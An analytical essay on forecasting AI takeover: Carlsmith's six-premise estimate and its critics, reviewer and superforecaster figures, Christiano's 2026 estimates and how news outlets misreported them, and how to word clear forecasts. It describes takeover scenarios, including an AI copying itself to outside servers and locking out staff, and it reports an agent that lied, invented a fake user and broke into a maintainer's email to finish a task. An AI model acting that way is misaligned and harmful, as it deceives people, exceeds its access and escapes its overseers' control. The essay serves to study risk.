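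The reviewer was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI takeover. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change people's minds but doubted that it would happen. He thought few systems would be able to do that much damage without also being able to take over. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this view and was thinking about revising his estimate for premise 5 to allow for a stronger link with premise 4. Raising it from 40% to 70% would increase the final probability from 5% to 9%.

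### The multiple-stage objection

Some critics think the method itself is flawed. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, presents Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that you can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. The example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%.

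By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. An even chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance overall, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Perhaps 2% was a reasonable forecast in August, but it was a mistake to assume that if Trump won the first four stages, he would still have only an even chance at each of the others.

Yudkowsky, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), blames three habits. People don't update their probabilities for later stages enough when they imagine the earlier stages happening. They forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. And they tend to give middling probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the final estimate, which favours the conclusion a sceptic already held.

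Soares makes the same complaint about Carlsmith's report. If you try to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, you will end up with a probability near 1 in 2^n, whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worries that the choice of method largely produced it.

Soares also objects that Carlsmith's setup favors survival, because catastrophe happens only if every premise is true. One could just as well list requirements for survival instead. In Soares's illustration, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), alignment turns out to be pretty easy (75%) and researchers take it seriously and competently (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and the person who made the estimates might feel just as modest as Carlsmith did.

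### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith answers that some claims do need many things to go a certain way. If somebody predicts that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, it makes sense to break the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. He thinks the skill lies in finding the steps an argument really has and making any common cause a separate premise. In Silver's case, one such premise could have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

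A short list of premises can also mislead, because it may leave out steps that the conclusion depends on. "AI will take over by 2070" is a single claim, but it can't come true unless people build capable systems, give them access and fail to correct them. Someone who assigns it a probability directly may not consider all of these steps.

Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems being affordable to build, 35% to aligned systems being harder to build than misaligned ones, and 20% to the resulting systems disempowering humans on a catastrophic scale. The product is again about 5%. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he already knew the answer from the longer version and admits he was used to thinking in six steps.

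He also doesn't accept that Soares's three requirements for survival are all necessary, and Soares's argument depends on that claim. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem.

Kaufman defends the method more generally. Yudkowsky had cited Kaufman's estimate of the odds of reviving frozen bodies as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replies that his probabilities were conditional and that he saw no other likely route to success. He adds that people who run websites routinely estimate how many visitors will complete each step towards a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the final rate. The comparison favours the method, because a website gets new data every day, while no one has data on other civilisations reaching premise 4.

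Soares gave the premises in the three-premise version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, for a 77% chance of catastrophe. His quick answers on the six-premise version came to 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy himself. But doubling the number of premises lowered his estimate by only 8 percentage points, while he and Carlsmith were 64 points apart on the same six premises.

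So most of that gap seems to come from disagreement about AI and the people who build it. Carlsmith thought so too. His main guess was that he was more optimistic than Soares on many questions, such as how easy alignment is, how suddenly AI will improve and how competently people will respond, and that these differences added up.

### Why the product is a lower bound

The product of the six numbers is the probability that all six premises are true. A catastrophe from power-seeking AI could also happen with one of them false, and the full probability includes those cases:

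P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe with all six premises true) + P(catastrophe with at least one false)

The second term can't be negative, so the product is a lower bound.

Carlsmith gives examples of scenarios that the steps leave out. People might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. They might accidentally release a misaligned system that nobody found attractive to deploy. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. People might also get alignment wrong even if it is easy.

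For these cases he would add a percentage point or two, taking the total to 6% or 7%. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he explained why he didn't add more. Premises 4 to 6 are part of nearly any story of this kind, and premise 1 is fairly easy to satisfy, so the missing cases are mostly ones where premise 2 or 3 is false. He didn't think these cases made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%.

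The 5% estimate is a lower bound only if the six numbers are right. If 40% is too high for premise 5, then 5% may be too high for the overall probability. The bound also covers only catastrophes from misaligned power-seeking, so other routes, such as gradual disempowerment, add to the total risk.

### How others filled in the premises

Carlsmith's employer, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked reviewers to assess the report and give their own estimates. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists twelve public reviews, two of them added in 2022 and 2023. The reviewers include philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so their answers aren't a survey of expert opinion.

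Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, generalists with strong records of predicting world events. They first answered alone, in September 2022, and then debated the premises with one another and with other superforecasters on a shared platform. Everyone could update their answers in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the final medians.

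| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median of the twelve reviewers | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems affordable | 65% | 70% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment harder | 40% | 57.5% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 13.5% | 5% |
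| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall, by 2070 | 5% | about 3% | 0.3% | 1% |

(Some reviewers skipped or merged premises, so a few of their medians rest on ten or eleven answers.)

The overall figures are medians of people's overall answers, and they don't equal the product of the medians above them. That product would be about 9% for the twelve reviewers, three times their median overall answer, and 0.2% for the superforecasters in May 2023, a fifth of theirs. The median answer on each premise may come from a different person, so the product of the medians may not match any one person's view.

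### Where they disagreed most

The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares), a ratio of nearly four million. Their answers varied least on incentives, from 20% to 90%. Answers on alignment difficulty ranged from 0.1% to 80%, and those on disempowerment from 0.5% or less to 95%. Thorstad's answers of 0.1% on alignment difficulty and 0.5% on disempowerment together reduce his overall estimate by a factor of 200,000. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave the 95%, thought much of the optimism about correction depends on warning shots that may never come.

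Among the superforecasters answering alone, the widest disagreement was about premise 4, where answers ran from 0.001% to 100%.

As a group, the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about what would happen after AI systems had caused a trillion dollars of damage. They expected AI systems to misbehave and do costly damage, but they also expected people to stop them. Up to premise 3 they were more worried than Carlsmith, with a running product of 42% against his 21%. Through premise 4 the running products were close, at 10% against his 13.5%. Carlsmith then put the chance of going from a trillion dollars of damage to existential catastrophe at 38%, while the superforecasters' medians imply 2%.

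Some of the disagreement about the last step is about ethics rather than AI. Carlsmith points out that whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question, and he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Tarsney's review raised the possibility that humans should have given the systems power anyway.

A few individual answers suggest that some forecasters had trouble with conditional questions. One superforecaster gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% for the overall probability. Multiplying all six of this person's answers gives about 0.007%, roughly 700 times lower than the direct estimate. The numbers would make sense if this forecaster had estimated each event from today's standpoint instead of assuming that the earlier premises were true. Good Judgment had asked the forecasters whether multiplying gave a different answer from estimating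 the conclusion directly.

People can also reach the same total for opposite reasons. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the chance of disempowerment at about 2%. Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being affordable by 2070 but thought enormous damage was nearly certain if people deployed misaligned ones. The engineer gave them a 90% chance of being affordable but put the chance of enormous damage at 10%, expecting warning shots and corrections to prevent it. If both learned that APS systems had arrived, Wallace's other estimates would imply a 17% chance of disempowerment and the engineer's about 4%.

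Carlsmith didn't move his estimate far towards the superforecasters'. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how much to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people are less worried than he is. Still, he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view, reasoning that higher estimates from them would have made him more confident in it, so lower ones should make him less confident.

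### What has aged

The latest of these estimates is from May 2023, when AI agents could do far less than the ones METR tested in 2026. Wallace's 10% for premise 1 now looks much too low, as do the 5% and 9% given by two of the superforecasters.

Suppose we set premise 1 to 100% and change nothing else. Carlsmith's 2021 product rises from 5% to 8%. The product of the superforecasters' medians rises from 0.2% to 0.3%, and Soares's three-premise estimate rises from 77% to 90%. Faster progress therefore does little to narrow the gap between these estimates, because most of the disagreement is about premises other than whether people could build such systems.

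Anyone who updates the probability of premise 1 should also re-estimate the other five, because those estimates averaged over all the dates when APS systems might arrive. An early arrival leaves developers less time to learn how to align the systems. It also leaves more years before 2070 in which something could go wrong. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI came after 2070, which suggests he thinks an early date makes the later steps more likely.

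## Forecasting errors that come from merging the steps

Carlsmith's 2021 report put the probability of affordable APS systems by 2070 at 65%, and the probability of a catastrophe from them at about 5%. Anyone who mistook the first number for the second would overstate the risk thirteenfold. The mistake is hard to make when both numbers appear together, but people often quote only one.

News coverage of Paul Christiano in November 2026 contains several examples of these errors. Christiano is an AI researcher who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation that September. He discussed takeover in three public lectures in Toronto and then on a podcast, and journalists reported his estimates quite differently.

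### A capability date is not a takeover date

The subtitle of the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government", is a claim about capability. In the interview, Christiano gave maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He gave a lower chance of a takeover in the same year, nearer to 10% than to 1%.

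A toy model shows how far apart the two dates can be. Suppose a system capable of taking over exists from today, and that each year there is a 5% chance that it gets an opportunity, tries and succeeds. The chance of a takeover within n years is then

1 − 0.95^n

which is 23% after five years and 40% after ten. It reaches 50% only after about 13.5 years. If there is only a 50% chance that the capable system exists at all, the five-year figure halves to about 11%, and the total never gets above 50% however long you wait.

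The 5% is made up, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Chance of takeover per year, once a system is capable | Chance within five years | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 69 years |
| 5% | 23% | 13.5 years |
| 20% | 67% | 3.1 years |
| 50% | 97% | 1 year |

The yearly chance probably wouldn't stay constant either, because systems might get better and gain more access, or people might improve their defences. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A steady 4% a year would add up to only 11.5% over three years, so he must have expected the risk to rise, to about 6% a year in the second and third years.

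Some forecast dates for AI capabilities are further from takeover than they look. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the forecast could come true while hardly anyone was using such machines, and before any of them had access to anything important.

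### The point of no return

Even if the forecast date moves 13 years later, relaxing would be a mistake, because the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a takeover, may come well before the takeover itself.

Suppose the data-centre system copies itself to outside servers on Tuesday and locks out the staff on Friday. Cutting the power on Monday would have stopped it. On Wednesday the staff still have their passwords and the cooling still works, but cutting the power would no longer stop the system because it has copies elsewhere.

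Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, made this argument in a 2020 post called "The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over". For his readers, people planning careers in AI safety, he argued that the date that matters is when they can no longer reduce the risk much. In two of his examples, this happens while no AI is in charge of anything. In one, a developer has a dangerous system safely contained, but other developers are about to build their own and there isn't time to dissuade them. In the other, AI persuasion tools have made public debate so bad that no government will take the problem seriously.

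If a takeover would happen in 2035 but the point of no return is in 2031, a research programme that needs six years to produce results has to start by 2025. Someone who planned around the takeover date would set the deadline at 2029, four years too late.

Christiano's main worry on the podcast has the same structure. He thinks AI companies' security is too weak to stop a rival country from stealing their models or methods. A company that saw its models going wrong might want to slow down, but after a theft it would expect the thief to race ahead. The theft could therefore be the point of no return, or close to it, even if the stolen model did nothing harmful for months.

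The point of no return also depends on who is trying to prevent the outcome. One company may lose the power to slow things down on the day of the theft, while two governments acting together might keep that power for another year. The point is also hard to use in a forecast, because nobody is likely to be sure at the time that it has passed.

### When the capability date is the right one to plan by

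Some people would say that forecasting a separate date for each step is dangerous, because once a system is capable of takeover, the other steps will follow within months. On this view, the capability date is the only one worth planning around.

Christiano comes close to merging the steps. He wrote in September that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. He also thinks the steps could follow one another quickly. He argues that once AI does all AI research, algorithms might improve more in six months than they have in nearly a decade. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a podcast scenario in which a group of AI agents gains control of the company that built it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. All of this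 might plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months.

In the toy model, this view amounts to a much higher chance of takeover per unit of time. If the chance is 5% per month instead of per year, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 13.5 months, and the difference between the two dates hardly matters for anything that takes years to prepare.

The gap between capability and takeover will be short only if three things are true. The capability has to be enough to beat existing defences, which is a much higher bar than Carlsmith's APS threshold. The system has to get access soon, which is quite likely if its developer puts it to work on AI research as soon as it is trained. And its goals have to favour an attempt. Christiano makes this last condition explicit by limiting his claim to superintelligence *without* more robust alignment. If developers solved alignment first, or kept the system on a machine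 with no connections, the gap could be very long.

Another, weaker argument for using the capability date doesn't require takeover to be quick. People insure a house when they buy it, without waiting until a fire is more likely than not. Similarly, safeguards should be ready when the danger begins, even if the risk is only 1% a year. This seems right for safeguards that are cheap or take a long time to build. But a reason to prepare by that date doesn't justify predicting that takeover will happen then.

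### Dropping the condition

Between September and November, Christiano gave five estimates that are easy to confuse.

| Date in 2026 | Estimate | Of what | Within | Assuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | 4%, 15% | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 1 year, 3 years | Nothing ("all-things-considered") |
| 9 November | "Something like a coin flip" | Takeover | 3 years | Developers build as fast as they can |
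| 16 November | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | Takeover or disempowerment | 1 year | Nothing stated |
| 16 November | "Significantly more than a 10% risk" | The same | 1 year | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |
| 16 November | "Maybe a 1/3 chance" | Superintelligence exists | 1 year | Developers don't slow down |

The 50% estimate comes from the first lecture, which *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length. Christiano called the risk of takeover within three years "high", and said it would be about 50% if development went as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would still be "exceptionally high" if they did. *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026) accurately reported that the 50% estimate assumed the fastest possible development, and added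 that Christiano didn't expect companies like OpenAI to build as fast as they could.

Four days later, Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, cited Dellinger's article but badly misstated its estimate. Wilkins opened by saying that a coin toss may be "the best odds we get" of avoiding a takeover "over the next year or so". That sentence shortened the period from three years to about one and left out the condition, so an estimate for the most reckless path became the best anyone could hope for. If the risk in the coin-flip scenario were spread evenly over the three years, it would be about 21% a year, so Wilkins more than doubled the first-year risk even for the most reckless path.

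Dellinger had quoted the headline's "dead or enslaved" from Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, not from Christiano. Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that AI misalignment would prevent people from living normally within a year. That included collateral damage, such as a major war, so it wasn't an estimate of takeover.

EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) did much better. The headline includes the condition, and the article explains that the three-year figure depends on what companies do. But the phrase "if labs fail to take proactive steps" suggests that any proactive steps would remove the danger, whereas Christiano thought much of it would remain.

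The 10% figure is a milder case. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the board member's exact words, but the headline makes them sound more precise than they were. Someone who remembered his 4% estimate from September might conclude that it had more than doubled. It may have, since he described the danger as more immediate than before. But 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%, so 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1% in relative terms. The two estimates were also for differently worded outcomes.

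To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, you need to know how likely the condition is and what happens otherwise. Suppose there is a 20% chance that developers go at full speed, with a 50% risk of takeover in three years, and an 80% chance that they don't, with a 20% risk. Then the overall risk is

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26%

Only the 50% figure is Christiano's. In November he gave no number for the slower path and no probability that developers would take it, so readers can't calculate his overall three-year figure from the 50%.

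His one-in-three estimate assumes that nobody slows down and his 10% estimate doesn't, so dividing the 10% by the one in three doesn't show that superintelligence would take over within the year about 30% of the time.

The coin-flip estimate is still just as useful. A government deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know both the risk at full speed and the risk if it steps in. An overall figure helps less because it already includes a guess about what the government will do.

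### "Nothing has happened so far"

If humans are still in charge in November 2027, it would be a mistake to conclude from this that Christiano was wrong. A forecaster who gives takeover a 10% chance expects no takeover nine times out of ten.

The quiet year would be evidence, just not much. Imagine that you think two forecasters are equally credible, one who says 10% and one who says 1%. No takeover happens. The first gave that a 90% chance and the second 99%, so your confidence in the first should fall from 50% to

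0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%

People make a similar mistake about capability. Go back to the toy model, with a 50% chance that a capable system exists and a 5% chance of takeover in each year that it does. After five years without a takeover, the probability that the system exists has fallen only to

(0.5 × 0.95^5) / (0.5 × 0.95^5 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

With a yearly chance of 50%, the same five years would bring it down to 3%. So people who believe takeover follows capability almost immediately can treat a quiet period as strong evidence that no system is capable yet. People who expect a long delay can't draw that reassuring conclusion.

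Years without a takeover are even weaker evidence about AIs' motives, since an AI that has had no real chance to seize power may behave well whatever its goals are. They also don't rule out that the point of no return has already passed.

Warnings are also hard to test because they may prevent what they warn about. If companies slow down because of Christiano's forecast and no takeover follows, that outcome won't show whether he was right to estimate even odds at full speed.

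### Misbehaviour and the power to take over

The opposite mistake is to read every report of an AI behaving badly as a sign that it could take over. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) starts with Christiano's three-year warning and then describes an incident he discussed in the same lecture. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge set by the UK AI Security Institute. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent tried to cover up what it had done, invented a fake user to argue that the request was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email.

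This behaviour is alarming and is good evidence about some of the steps. The agent was willing to lie and break into an account to finish a task, so whatever inhibitions it had were weak. It also had enough skill to do both, and enough access to reach a real person. But the obstacle was one volunteer or employee who maintained a piece of software. Christiano used "takeover" to mean a situation in which people who wanted to stop the AIs would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Fooling one maintainer is very weak evidence that an AI could bring that about.

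Christiano used the incident to show how AIs learn to game their goals, which concerns motive. A reader who sees it right after "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" could easily take it as proof of capability too. Readers could take the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 the same way, although the models mostly used basic techniques against weak defences.

A better argument treats such incidents as symptoms of approaching disaster. Christiano told the Toronto audience that people had seen "roughly the things we might expect to see" shortly before something very bad. This is persuasive only if those things would be unlikely when nothing very bad is coming. Suppose you start with a 10% chance that disaster is near, and incidents like these are 90% likely if it is. If they are 50% likely even when it isn't, because sloppy agents with too much access cause trouble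 anyway, seeing them raises your estimate to about 17%. If they are only 10% likely when it isn't, your estimate rises to 50%. The disagreement should therefore be about how often fairly weak systems would do such things. Judging by the break-ins, it looks to me as if they would do them quite often.

### How the question is worded

The AI Impacts survey also shows how much an answer can depend on the wording. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each researcher one of three questions. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second named a narrower cause, human inability to control future advanced AI systems. The third repeated the first with a limit of 100 years.

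| Cause in the question | People who answered | Gave at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

The second result would be inconsistent if it came from one person. Every catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances, so the narrower cause can't be more probable than the broader one. Perhaps naming a cause makes the catastrophe easier to imagine. But no individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one of the questions.

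The medians also make the difference between the groups look bigger than it is. Many people answer with round numbers such as 5% or 10%, and the median jumps from one to the other when the share giving at least 10% passes one half. That share differed by only four percentage points, a gap that chance alone would produce roughly one time in ten with groups of this size. The doubling of the median is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

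Other effects of wording in the survey are much larger. As in the older survey that Carlsmith found inconsistent, researchers expected machines to master every task long before every occupation, giving an even chance of all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The even chance for all tasks was also 17 years away when people named a year for a given probability, but 34 years away when they named a probability for a given year.

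These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and its *FAQ* describes the results as "coming soon". Anyone comparing the two surveys will have to check that the questions match before concluding that researchers changed their minds.

### One number for "doom"

People in AI safety often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to disaster. The problem with the question is that "disaster" can mean several outcomes, and Christiano gave them different probabilities in his April 2023 post, "My views on 'doom'". He gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in the same ten years.

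The 46% was a sum:

22% (takeover) + 9% (most people die for other reasons) + 15% (other ways of ruining the future) = 46%

Other causes of mass death included more destructive wars, and other ways of ruining the future included a permanent dystopia. Takeover accounted for the remaining 11 points of the 20%, so he expected about half of takeovers to kill most people. You could truthfully have reported his p(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46%.

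These numbers are mainly of historical interest now. Christiano's 15% from September 2026 covers only three years, while his 22% from 2023 had no such limit, so it would also be a mistake to read the lower number as a sign that he had become less worried.

In the first Toronto lecture he again distinguished takeover from death. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, and said a takeover would end human self-determination even if they didn't. Wells's article has the subheading "AI will probably kill most of us, a top AI researcher said". This seems to come from another remark, that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The most likely cause can still have a probability below 50%. If someone has a 30% chance of dying from AI, 25% from heart disease, 20% from cancer and 25% from all other causes combined,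 AI is the most likely cause, but there is a 70% chance they will die of something else.

Other headlines blur the outcome. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) covered a September statement in which Christiano wrote that "most people could die", which would be horrific but isn't extinction. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reported him as suggesting that AI "may try to take over" within three years, but he had been talking about takeovers that succeed. The difference matters because if there is a 40% chance of an attempt and a quarter of attempts succeed, the chance of a takeover is 10%.

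The vaguest example is Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026). Its subheading mentions threats to human survival, critical infrastructure and livelihoods. The headline could mean a 50% chance that AI puts many people out of work by 2030 or a 50% chance that it kills everyone by then.

### Writing a clear forecast

Forecasters can define the outcome much more clearly than this. In May and June 2026, Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Readers who disagree with these estimates can still tell roughly which events would count. But the estimates are little guide to the probability of takeover, because the damage threshold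 is a tenth of the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and an event that killed 50 people would count even if it caused less damage.

"Will AI take over soon?" has none of these virtues. Here is one way to rewrite it:

*What is the probability that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, AI systems acting against the wishes of their developers and users gain so much power that no government or group of governments could stop them, and then keep it for at least a year?*

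| A forecast should state | In the rewritten question |
|---|---|
| Which step it is about | Success, not the capability or an attempt |
| The cause | AI systems acting against people's wishes, which leaves out a coup by people with obedient AIs |
| The outcome | No government or group of governments could stop them, whether or not anyone dies |
| How long it lasts | At least a year |
| The period | Three years, with a first and last day |
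| The conditions | Missing so far |
| Who made the estimate, when, and how firmly | For the forecaster to add |

A forecast that depends on conditions needs more than one probability. A forecaster could give one probability assuming that developers build as fast as they can, one assuming that they don't, and one overall. The overall figure has to lie between the other two, which gives a useful check. Answers of 50%, 20% and 10%, in that order, are inconsistent because the overall figure is lower than both of the others.

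Requiring disempowerment to last "at least a year" is a compromise. Disempowerment has to be permanent, but nobody could ever confirm permanence, and a year is long enough to rule out a crisis that people bring under control. A stricter forecaster could require ten years.

Forecasters can't build a track record on AI takeover, because it would happen at most once. It therefore helps to ask them about earlier steps too. For example, will any developer report by the end of 2027 that an AI agent kept copies of itself running on outside computers for a month after the developer tried to shut them down? People could settle that question, and a forecaster who did badly on it would deserve less trust on takeover.
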